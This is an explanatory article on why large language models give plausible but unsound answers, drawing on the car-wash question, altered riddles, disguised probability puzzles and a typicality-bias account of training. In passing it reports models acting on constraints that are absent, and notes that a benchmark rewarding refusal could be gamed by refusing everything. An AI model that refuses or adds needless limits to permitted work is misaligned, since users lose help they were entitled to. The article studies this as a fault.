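# Limits of large language models in complex decision-making: plausible answers, sound answers and what human review can catch

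## How can an answer be plausible without being sound?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting what is likely to come next, one small piece at a time. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people now ask them about contracts, medical treatment, investments and staffing, as well as for drafts and summaries. The replies nearly always read well, but they may not fit the case the person described, as a question about a car wash shows.

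A question about a car wash spread across social media in February 2026. A user writes, "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 100 meters away," and then asks, "Should I walk or drive?" *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) uses this wording; the original post, on Mastodon, gave the distance as 50 metres. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. The person who posted the question tried it on four chat assistants, and all four recommended walking.

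"Walk" sounds right because it is good advice on most similar questions. When someone asks whether to walk or drive a short distance, usually only the person has to get there, and walking a hundred metres takes a minute or two and avoids parking. About 70% of the wrong answers Jo collected from Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the question as a problem about distance. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) call this pull salience bias. Prominent details, especially numbers, draw the model towards a comparison or calculation, and it fails to examine a precondition of the whole task. Missing knowledge doesn't explain this well, since the models they probed could often supply the relevant common sense once the researchers removed the misleading framing.

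The answer to the car-wash question depends on a hidden constraint, a condition that the question implies but does not state. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that such constraints are common in practical advice. The nearest pharmacy may not be able to fill a particular prescription, and the cheapest copy shop may not be authorized to certify a document.

The user gives the purpose of the trip in the first sentence, and walking would not get the car clean on any reading of the question. IBM Think's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* reports that some people on social media blamed the question instead of the models. They have a point, because someone who asks whether to walk or drive can normally do either, so the question suggests that walking would work. Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist at IBM, adds in the same article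 that users would soon tire of an assistant that kept asking what they meant.

### Surface plausibility and soundness

An answer has *surface plausibility* when it seems right because it resembles the usual answers to similar questions, whether or not it fits this one. A *sound answer* follows from the facts and aims of the particular case. Plausible answers are usually sound too, because the usual answers became usual by fitting most cases. A plausible answer is unsound when some detail of the case makes the usual advice wrong.

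A correct answer can also be unsound. If the user instead wants to buy a gift card at the same car wash, walking is right. A model that answers "drive" to both versions gets the first one right, but its answer does not depend on whether the car needs to be there. It may favour driving as the cautious option. Li and colleagues build their tests on pairs like this because one right answer is weak evidence that a model has responded to the case.

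Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, count a response as a reasoning failure if it departs markedly from logical coherence, relevance to the context or factual correctness. They also include performance that looks adequate but breaks when the task changes slightly. The advice to walk is coherent, and its facts are true (100 metres is a short walk). It fails only on relevance to the context, which a reader cannot judge without going back to the question.

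### How a model produces an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* uses the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___", where "right", "around" and "back" are all plausible. The software picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Because of this randomness, the same question can get different answers.

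In the notation of Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, the probability of a whole text is a product of these single steps:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the tokens, and the bar means "given". Each token depends on the tokens chosen before it. If a reply opens by recommending walking, the likely continuation is reasons for walking, because those usually follow such a recommendation. A wrong answer can therefore come with a fluent justification.

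The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In *pretraining* the model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. OpenAI describes models learning from trillions of words in this way. At each position the training program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually follows. If that token is "right" and the model gave it a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.69; at 0.05 it is about 3.0. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the penalty. The penalty measures how well the model's predictions match what people wrote, not whether the writer was right or whether the same words would suit another reader's situation.

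Pretraining yields a *base model*, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. In Lambert's example, Llama 3.1 405B Base is prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gives George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the second stage, gives Bush's name and dates in office, then stops.

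That second stage is *post-training*, which shapes a model's answers. Lambert divides it into three methods, and they differ in what the developer treats as a good answer:

- In instruction fine-tuning, the developer supplies example questions with well-written answers, and the model learns to predict those answers token by token. This mainly teaches the format of a helpful reply.
- Preference fine-tuning starts from people comparing alternative answers to the same question. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate *reward model* learns to predict which answer people would prefer, and further training moves the language model towards answers that score well. The score applies to the whole response, and much of what it captures is style.
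- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses problems whose results a program can check, typically in mathematics or coding. The model attempts each problem, and training reinforces the attempts that reach the correct result. Training may go over the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times, where instruction fine-tuning usually makes one or two passes through its examples.

DeepSeek's R1, the model that made verifiable rewards popular in early 2025, used 147,000 hours of chip time for reinforcement learning, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining its base model. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning has since taken a growing share of the computing used to train leading models. Of these training signals, only the verifiable reward tests whether a result is correct, and it can do so only where a program or someone with an answer key can check.

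### Thinking mode

Many current models have a *thinking mode*, a setting in which they write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. *HRBench* (2026), a benchmark of methods for switching between such settings, defines it as a control on how many tokens the model may use for this reasoning. The model generates the reasoning token by token, like the rest of its output. The reasoning can help because the answer then depends on it as well as on the question. Once the text includes "the car has to be at the car wash", the model is much less likely to recommend walking.

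The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, presents two responses to a riddle, both adapted from real systems. The riddle describes something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. The system without reasoning answers "a sugar cube". It explains that a white cube looks dark once in the coffee and adds that "the answer fits the riddles nicely". The reasoning system checks a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against each line and settles on the coffee bean. The sugar-cube answer comes with an explanation for every line of the riddle, so a hurried reader might well accept it.

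A model can do more or less thinking, and more thinking takes more time and money. OpenAI's reasoning models have an effort setting that runs from none to maximum, and Google's Gemini has a similar one. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chips for running language models, reports that raising DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's effort setting from 25 to 100 lifts its average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, with roughly two and a half times as much output. *HyperThink* (2026), a paper on more efficient reasoning, notes that a model with thinking switched off can still work through a problem in visible steps within its answer.

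A test result means little unless the tester names both the model and its settings. Chris Hay, an IBM scientist, told IBM Think that the models failing the car-wash question were typically smaller or had thinking switched off. Danilevsky thought the question no longer worked at all, because it was all over Reddit and the models had learned it. If so, a right answer today may be due more to the question's fame than to any general improvement, and only a new question of the same kind could show which.

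### What models can do in late 2026

The car-wash error needs explaining because the models that make it can do a great deal. The strongest models of late 2026 often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and many benchmarks that were hard for models in 2025 no longer distinguish the leading ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose evidence stops before December 2025, already recorded gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and models have since overcome several of the limits it listed. Its description of their abilities as "jagged" has held up better. The term means that a system can excel on difficult tests and still fail at some basic tasks.

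### Checkable tasks and judgement tasks

Suppose a company's accountant asks a model for the tax due on a taxable profit of 400,000 at a flat rate of 25%. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that the answer is 100,000. This is a *checkable task*, one whose result people can test at once against a clear standard. Writing a proof or a program that comes with tests is also a checkable task.

The company's directors ask the model whether to start selling in a neighbouring country. It returns a well-organised memo that recommends studying local demand, finding a distribution partner and launching a small pilot before committing more money. This is a *judgement task*, meaning that there is no answer key at the time of decision, and aims conflict, facts are missing or results come late. The memo may be excellent advice, but it would read just as well with another company's name at the top, and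 the directors cannot calculate whether it suits theirs.

The same job, and often the same document, can contain both checkable questions and questions of judgement. Deciding whether a particular expense is deductible can take judgement, and the market-entry memo may contain a currency conversion that someone should check. The car-wash question is closer to the checkable kind, since everyone agrees on the answer once it is pointed out. That makes it a convenient test but limits what it can prove. A model could give good or bad advice on the new market whether or not it gets the car-wash question right. Finding out how far the error carries over to judgement tasks requires evidence from those tasks.

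### What makes a decision complex

Management researchers have explained fairly precisely why choices like the directors' are hard. *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) lists entering a new market among its examples of strategic decisions, which are commitments of resources that shape an organisation's long-term performance. The stakes in such decisions are high, and the parts depend on one another. For example, the right price for the kitchen equipment depends on the distributor, and the choice of distributor depends on how much the company plans to sell. Four other features matter most when the adviser is a language model.

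**Conflicting aims.** A low price in the new country would win customers but reduce this year's profit. Allen and McDonald describe this kind of conflict as one between short-term profitability and long-term competitive position. The right balance depends on what the owners want and how long they can wait, information a model lacks unless someone supplies it.

**Missing facts.** Nobody knows how the local competitors will respond, and there may be no close precedent. Other facts are missing only from the prompt. The directors may know that their best engineer is about to leave, or that the bank will not extend the company's credit, and may not think to mention it. Such a fact can change the answer, as the car does in the car-wash question, but here the model cannot infer it from the wording.

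**Irreversible steps.** The company can end a trial with a distributor at modest cost, but a factory lease or a public promise to retailers is harder to undo and narrows its choices in later years. Advice that is right on average can therefore be wrong for a company that could not survive a bad outcome.

Feedback on strategic decisions is late and noisy. Sales figures two years on will reflect the decision, but also the exchange rate, a competitor's mistakes and luck, so they may not show whether the decision was sound. The directors learn slowly from such results, and a developer who wanted to reward good strategic advice in training would face the same problem. On the day of the vote, the directors have only the memo and their own knowledge of the business. If the memo has missed the constraint that matters, they may not be able to tell from its prose.

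## Do models answer the question asked or the familiar one it resembles?

One wrong answer to the car-wash question doesn't show whether a model lacks some piece of common sense or has given the answer to a more common question. To find out which, researchers give the model both a well-known problem and an *altered problem*, a version with a detail changed so that the familiar answer is wrong. A model that works from the details should do well on both, as long as the altered version is no harder, while a model that goes by resemblance should do well on the original but repeat its answer, or its style of answer, where it no longer fits.

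Researchers can also change a problem's wording without changing its solution. *A Peek into Token Bias* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) did this with a puzzle about finding the fastest three of twenty-five horses when only five can race at a time. Replacing the horses with bunnies or other animals doesn't change the number of races needed, but GPT-4 and a Claude model of the time solved the horse version more often. Those models are long out of date, and later experiments have given stronger models harder versions of the test.

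### Riddles with the trick removed

For *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, which is simply three days after Friday. In another altered riddle, the question is how a horse on a five-metre rope reached food three metres away.

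Nine models, among them GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each of the 60 questions ten times with thinking mode off. Each request contained one question and asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. Another language model marked the 5,400 responses, and its marks agreed closely with those of a person who checked 240 of them. The researchers also had 100 adults each write answers to six of the questions at Princeton University, with no time limit.

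| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models: correct answers | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People: correct answers | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Models: answers that used a trick | 82.7% | 49.7% |
| People: answers that used a trick | 63.3% | 11.6% |

People and models had similar average scores across both kinds of riddle (65.8% and 67.9%), so a single score would have hidden the difference. Of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles, 90.8% relied on a clever reinterpretation that the riddle didn't need. The scores in the table count any logically valid answer as correct. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept only the intended answer, but found that some altered riddles do allow a clever solution. The pattern was the same under the stricter marking.

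Only Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the large majority of altered riddles literally. It scored 91% overall but still did significantly worse on them than on the originals. Every other model answered more than a third of the altered riddles as if there were still a trick. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest models in the group, had one of the largest drops.

The researchers then checked whether the models had memorised the riddles. They gave each model the first 40% of an original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly, which is hardly possible without having seen them. The models that could recite more riddles also solved more of the originals. Memorisation helped models with the original riddles but hindered them with the altered ones. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original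 (odds ratio 1.43, where a value above 1 means better odds of a right answer) and the less likely it was to solve the altered version (0.76).

Models appear to rely on memory in other puzzles too. *Reasoning or Memorization* (2026) tests them on *xiehouyu*, two-part Chinese sayings whose first half works like a riddle. Leading Chinese models wrote 40.6% more text on newly invented sayings than on existing ones, yet their accuracy was 23.6 points lower. Leading models trained mainly on English lost less than 10 points, possibly because they had seen far less Chinese text and so had less to recall. A model may also answer a familiar question in place of the one asked without recalling a particular text. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) describes puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad in which solvers work out an unfamiliar language from translated examples. When some examples were deleted, three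 leading models sometimes gave answers that the remaining examples ruled out. The models may have remembered the published solution or filled the gap with a pattern from better-documented languages, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Expecting a trick in these riddles is reasonable, since nearly every text that ends with "How is that possible?" has one. Fascendini and colleagues accept this but argue that the models still failed to check whether that expectation fit the question they were given. The human participants read the same wording and mostly did check. They also had an advantage, because each of them answered three original and three altered riddles in one sitting and could notice the mixture, while the models saw each question alone.

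### Probability puzzles and medical exams

Unlike a riddle, a probability puzzle leaves no room for argument about the right answer. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant tries to pick the one door out of three that has a car behind it. The host, who knows where the car is, then opens one of the other two doors, always one without the car, and offers the chance to switch. Switching wins two times in three, and many websites explain why.

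Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, kept the doors, the host and the offer to switch from the Monty Hall problem but changed what the contestant wants. Behind the doors are a car, an ordinary sheep and a "golden" sheep worth far more than the car. Only the contestant can tell the sheep apart. After the contestant picks a door, the host opens one of the other two that has a sheep behind it, choosing at random if both do, and reveals the ordinary sheep.

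The contestant's first choice was equally likely to be any of the three. If it was the golden sheep, the host had to show the ordinary one. If it was the car, the host would show the ordinary sheep half the time. If it was the ordinary sheep, the host could only have shown the golden one, and that didn't happen. The probability that the contestant already has the golden sheep is therefore

(1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0) = 2/3

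and the contestant should stay. Several models recommended switching.

This was one of 20 counterintuitive problems that Avena and colleagues set alongside 50 standard exercises from a university textbook. They ran eight models with and without thinking mode, four times on each problem. Average accuracy was 96% on the textbook exercises and 59% on the counterintuitive problems, where ChatGPT 5.4 with thinking did best at 84%. Thinking mode made little difference to the textbook scores but a good deal to the others. The counterintuitive problems may simply be harder, so the gap between the two sets is weak evidence about the effect of resemblance. Better evidence comes from comparing famous paradoxes with disguised versions that use the same mathematics. The models were close to perfect on nearly all the famous versions and lost over 20% on average on the disguised ones. Some of the stronger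 models named the original problem despite the disguise, so the true effect of familiarity could be larger.

A simpler method alters exam questions by replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers". It comes from *None of the Others* (2025) by Salido, Gonzalo and Marco. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied it to MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions. A clinician checked 100 altered questions and confirmed that the new option was correct in 68. Six models then answered both versions of these 68, prompted to reason step by step. The only two reasoning models in the group had the smallest drops: DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 right to 57 and OpenAI's o3-mini from 65 to 54. Llama 3.3 70B went from 55 to 29.

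A model that works out the diagnosis should notice that the right treatment is missing from the list. But the altered version is also harder, because it requires rejecting every remaining option, whereas exam candidates normally look for the best one on offer. Bedi and colleagues had no doctors or students take both versions for comparison. A correct answer also does not guarantee sound reasoning. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) found that models sometimes chose a correct "Something else" option after faulty reasoning, which accounted for about 11% of GPT-4o's flawed multiple-choice responses. All six models in the medical study are now more than a year old, so its results are weak evidence of how a current model would perform.

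### Which words in the prompt drive the choice

The car-wash question has no famous original for a model to reproduce, but most models still got it wrong in early 2026. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, reports a test by Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one service. On a single try, 11 of the 53 models correctly answered that the user should drive. Over ten tries, five gave that answer every time and 33 never did. Some right answers came with reasons that had little to do with the car. Perplexity's Sonar gave the right answer on its first run, on the grounds that walking burns calories, producing food takes energy and driving 50 metres therefore pollutes less. On ten further runs, its answers repeated the argument about food but concluded that the user should walk.

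Li and colleagues wanted to know which part of the prompt was responsible. They used seven open models, whose exact probabilities anyone can read off, and computed a score at each distance d:

s(d) = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A positive score favours walking; at 2.2, "walk" is about nine times as probable as "drive". They moved the car wash to 14 distances between 10 metres and 100 kilometres and did the same with a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if it is near. If the need for the car settled the matter, the car-wash score would stay below zero at every distance. What they found was closer to

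s_car wash(d) ≈ s_coffee shop(d) + δ

where δ is a roughly constant shift towards driving, between −2.0 and −10.1 depending on the model. The two curves had nearly the same shape, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97. So the purpose of the trip did count for something, but the models weighed it against the distance when it should have overruled it. Six of the seven recommended walking at 100 metres. They changed to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres, much as they would for a coffee.

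The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, answered correctly, but its curve shows that it handled the constraint no better than the others. It favours walking only weakly, with a score of 0.9 even for a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a shift of −2.5 was enough to keep its answer at driving.

Li and colleagues also masked or replaced parts of the prompt. Hiding the distance moved every model towards driving. Changing the words about washing the car had smaller effects, in different directions. The sizes of all these effects depended heavily on what replaced the missing words, so the researchers treat the results only as a rough indication that the distance affects the models' answers more than the goal does.

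They then tested a wider range of everyday choices. Over 142 prompts with a hidden constraint, 14 models averaged 84.2% accuracy. Most of the trouble came from cases like the car wash, where an object has to be at the destination. Accuracy on those cases averaged 61.5%. On scenarios that came in three versions, accuracy rose from 70.0% to 84.3% as the misleading cue got weaker, which is consistent with two competing influences.

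### Missing a constraint and imagining one

Scores like these count only the cases in which a constraint applies. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of scenarios that differ by one small edit, such as replacing a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if the edit clearly reversed the better choice. They measure *selectivity*, S = p_A − p_R, where p_A is how often the model picks the more demanding action when the constraint applies and p_R is how often it picks that action after the edit removes the constraint. A model that always chose to drive would score zero because p_A and p_R would be equal.

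All ten models tested made more mistakes by acting on a constraint that was absent than by missing one that applied. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint that applied but acted on an absent one 18% of the time, compared with 31% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for the human raters. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest selectivity of the models at 0.88, about level with the raters at 0.87, although the raters' own judgements had also been used to choose which pairs to keep, which inflates their score. Some models still missed constraints that applied. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, the models chose driving in only 46% of their answers on average.

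Models did much worse on SaliTrap, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues. Its 1,145 requests all depend on something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. The impossibility is hidden among figures that suggest a calculation. A model passes if it identifies the problem and declines to carry out the task. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of 12 models, at 54.8%, and eight models scored below 30%. The more numbers a request contained, the more often the models failed. GLM-5.1 recognised the impossibility but went ahead anyway on 44% of the items. When the researchers took such cases from four models and asked about the underlying fact alone, all four gave a sound answer more than 90% of the time.

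Both studies found that a prominent number can outweigh relevant knowledge the model has. Their scores differ partly because Wu and colleagues rewrote requests in which a strong reasoning model had spotted the trap, and kept ones that exposed a failure. Their test, SaliTrap, is also stricter. Li and colleagues offered two options, one of them right, while a SaliTrap request has no workable option, so the model must turn down what the user asked for. But SaliTrap has no matched requests that are possible, so a model that treated every request as impossible would score very well on it, and the pairs show that excessive caution is a real fault. The studies also reached different conclusions about whether a warning in the prompt fixes the problem.

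### A catalogue of brainteasers

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) sorted failures of this sort into 20 categories, with five questions for each. In one category, the traveler has to bring an object along, as when someone asks whether to walk or sail to the dock where their boat needs repairs. In another, the fix requires the thing that is broken, as with googling advice about a dead internet connection. Others rely on stereotypes, the exact scope of a word or what an observer could see from a given spot.

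Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking mode scored 80.3%, the highest of eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI. GPT-5.4 scored 70.7% without thinking, and the much older GPT-4o scored 39.7%. The models did worst on questions about an object that must come along and questions about the observer's viewpoint, averaging 40% on each. Scores in Chinese were only 2.6 points lower on average, so the English phrasing doesn't explain the errors.

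Tang also counted how many questions each model got right on every run. Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking did so on 74.0% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an accuracy of 74.3% but was right every time on only 58.0%, which means many of its correct answers depended on luck. The measure is stricter with more runs, but the paper is inconsistent about how many there were. It reports ten runs per question, but also 300 responses per model for 100 questions, which would be three runs each.

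That uncertainty affects the comparison of thinking modes. Overall, thinking added 3.0 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 3.3 for GPT-5.4, but the changes within categories were much larger. Both models improved on questions about social intent, by 33.3 and 26.7 points, while GPT-5.4 lost 26.7 points on everyday physics and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 20 on questions about the scope of a word. Tang concludes that longer reasoning can lead a model to abandon a correct first impression. Changes of 26.7 and 33.3 points are possible with 15 answers per category but not with 50, which suggests there were three runs. If so, GPT-5.4's drop in physics amounts to four answers, all on the same five questions, which is weak evidence that thinking does harm.

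Two models appear in all three of these studies, and their scores vary widely with the test:

| Test | What counts as right | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, constraint present | Choosing the action that meets the constraint | 100% | 92% |
| Li and colleagues, constraint absent | Choosing the simpler action | 82% | 69% |
| Tang, without thinking | Matching the answer key | 77.3% | 70.7% |
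| Wu and colleagues | Spotting an impossible request and declining it | 44.5% | 41.2% |

### How much trick questions can prove

Much of this variation comes from how the researchers chose their questions. Tang started from published lists of AI failures. Wu and colleagues say they built SaliTrap to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how common those weaknesses are in everyday use. A score of 45% on such a test therefore doesn't mean that a model gets half of ordinary practical questions wrong. This problem affects the paired experiments less. Li and colleagues fixed their 100 pairs before showing any to a model, and Fascendini and colleagues took riddles from the internet and compared each with its own altered copy. Their results show that a small change in the facts often fails to change a model's answer, but not how often a real user's question differs from the usual one in a way that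 matters.

People get these questions wrong too. Opper had 10,000 people answer the car-wash question through a polling company, and only 71.5% chose to drive. Tang calls the BrainBench questions trivially easy for humans but had no formal human baseline, and the car-wash poll is a reason not to assume this. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), which compares 25 models with human participants, argues that both rely on similar pattern matching in everyday reasoning. That may well be right, and it would make the models' errors less strange. But people and models went wrong on different questions in the riddle experiment, so someone who judges a model's reliability by what a person would find easy will misjudge it.

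Newer models provide good evidence that the problem is fading. GPT-5.4 scored 31 points more than GPT-4o on BrainBench. On SimpleBench, a multiple-choice test with many trick questions, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7%, compared with 83.7% for people. By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had reached 76.4%. In September 2026, according to Tabbit's account of the leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra Pro had scores of 86.6% and 86.5%, both above the human score. That human score comes from only nine people, who answered 25 questions each, so it is safer to say that the models have matched people than that they have surpassed them.

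Other results from autumn 2026 also support this, with some qualifications. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive games in which memorised answers should be of little use. MindStudio, a software vendor, notes that OpenAI's set-up preserved the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and that the same model scored 62.7% in the standard set-up. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) uses puzzles posted to an online forum. GPT-6.1 solved 74.8% of a set of 255, and 17 puzzles went unsolved by any of the nine models compared. Many of those are hard for anyone, so failures on them are better evidence of the limits of puzzle-solving than of mistaking one question for another.

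Models have improved less evenly on the car-wash question itself. In a later Opper poll of 50 models, 36 of the 49 votes cast were still for walking, although many of the models were well behind the leaders. A model could earn a high score on trick questions either by reading each one closely or by learning to expect a trick, the habit that led models to get so many of the altered riddles wrong. Only matched pairs can distinguish these explanations, and the newest models in the paired experiments are the versions that Li and colleagues tested in July 2026.

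## Why does training favour the typical answer?

A language model's training text and the ratings people later give its answers both favour familiar answers, for different reasons. A test of correctness can reward an answer nobody expected, as seems to have happened in mathematics in 2026.

### Pretraining and probable text

In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) asked how learning to predict the next word of internet text would affect a model's behaviour. They expected the model to do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability has no bearing on which answer is right.

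Their argument uses Bayes' rule, which splits the model's choice into two factors (∝ means "is proportional to"):

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the input, and the second measures how common that answer is as a piece of text. If a task has only one right answer, the first factor should be zero for every other candidate, and the second shouldn't matter. But a model's estimate of the fit is rarely exact, so the first factor is nonzero for several candidates, and the more common text has an advantage.

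McCoy and colleagues tested this with a cipher called rot-13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. Decoding takes the same mechanical steps whatever the message. Even so, GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of messages when the answer was an ordinary sentence, and 13% when it was an improbable string such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" In another test, the researchers changed one word of an ordinary sentence, so that some people's names "were chanted for security reasons". GPT-4 decoded the word as "changed". GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 made this kind of substitution more often than they gave the correct sentence.

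For example, suppose the letters alone make "chanted" five times as likely as "changed", but "changed" is 20 times as common in such a sentence. Together, these factors make "changed" four times as likely as "chanted", even though the model has read the letters fairly well.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Li and colleagues found a similar sum in the car-wash question, where the purpose of the trip only shifted the models' usual tendency. The similarity doesn't prove a common cause, but we would expect it if the details of a case have to outweigh the usual answer.

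How often a task appears online also affects how well a model does it. People on internet forums hide spoilers with rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet. A shift of 12 is no more complicated, but it is rare. GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages for the three most common shifts and under 3% for every other shift. When given a message about a university professor with a shift of 10, it instead produced a very common piece of text, Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

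McCoy and colleagues claim only that improbable answers are harder for models, not impossible. They left post-training out of the analysis because pretraining was a much longer stage. That was reasonable for the models of the time, but reinforcement learning now uses a larger share of computing.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) ran some of their earlier tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. It did far better than its predecessors but still decoded only 47% of the least probable messages, against 92% of the most probable. The gap between rare and common versions of the same task had almost disappeared. For example, the model correctly formed acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for first letters. When the researchers made the tasks harder, for instance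 by asking it to sort words that all began with "i", the model again did better on the common version.

So reasoning training weakened the effect but did not remove it, at least in a model that is now two years old. The altered riddles are more recent evidence that familiar text still influences models' answers, though Fascendini and colleagues tested the models with thinking mode off.

### Raters prefer familiar text

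Post-training could correct this leaning, since people who compare answers can mark down one that doesn't fit the question. But Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that these raters have a *typicality bias*, a tendency to prefer familiar text even when an alternative is equally correct. This fits older findings in psychology that people tend to like what they have met before and more readily believe text that is easy to process.

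Zhang and colleagues write the reward that an answer earns as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

where

- x is the question and y is one possible answer;
- r is the reward, the score that stands for the raters' preferences;
- r_true is the part of the reward due to the answer's real quality;
- π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the base model, fresh from pretraining, gives to the answer, which serves as a measure of how typical it is;
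- α is the strength of the typicality bias, and would be zero if raters cared only about quality;
- ε is noise that depends on the question alone, so it can't favour one answer over another.

To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a public collection of answers rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Across 6,874 pairs of answers matched by question and correctness rating, the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base as the measure of typicality and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, each give or take 0.07.

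Preference training usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If two answers are equally good but one uses words that are on average 2.7 times as probable, then at α = 0.57 raters would choose the more typical answer about 64% of the time.

However, two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and a helpfulness rating can reflect those differences. Familiar wording is often clearer, so some of the measured bias may be a reasonable preference for better writing.

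### From the raters' taste to the model's answers

Preference training doesn't simply maximise the reward. It usually also charges the model for moving away from where it started, and so maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far its probabilities have moved from the base model's. The number β sets the price of moving. This problem has a known exact solution:

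π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

where π* is the model that perfect training would reach. Zhang and colleagues put their expression for the reward into this solution. The typicality term becomes exp((α/β) · log π_ref), which is just π_ref to the power α/β, and so

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Any typicality bias makes γ greater than 1, and raising probabilities to a power greater than 1 widens the gaps between them. The noise term drops out because it is the same for every answer to a question.

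Suppose a question has three equally good answers, to which the base model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Let α = 0.57, the lower of the two estimates, and assume β = 0.19, a value chosen to make γ exactly 4.

| Answer | Base probability | To the power 4 | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 87% |
| B | 0.3 | 0.0081 | 11% |
| C | 0.2 | 0.0016 | 2% |

The model used to give answer C once in five tries and now gives it about once in 45, though C is as good as the other two. This is *mode collapse*, the narrowing of a model's answers to a few typical ones. A larger β makes the collapse milder. At β = 0.57, γ is 2 and the model gives answer A 66% of the time.

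Real answers are seldom exactly equal in quality, so it is worth asking how much better an unusual answer must be to catch up. Write q for r_true and p for the base probability. Answers A and C are equally likely after training when

γ · ln p_A + q_A / β = γ · ln p_C + q_C / β

Multiplying by β and rearranging gives the advantage that C needs. Since βγ equals α + β, it is

q_C − q_A = (α + β) · ln(p_A / p_C)

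With the numbers above, that comes to 0.76 × ln 2.5, or about 0.70. Without the bias it would be 0.19 × ln 2.5, or 0.17. On the Bradley–Terry scale, an unbiased rater would prefer C to A 54% of the time if C's advantage were 0.17, and 67% of the time if it were 0.70. So with the bias, C would have to be clearly better than A, not just slightly better. This result depends less on the assumed β than the table does, because the bias adds α · ln(p_A / p_C), here 0.52, whatever β is.

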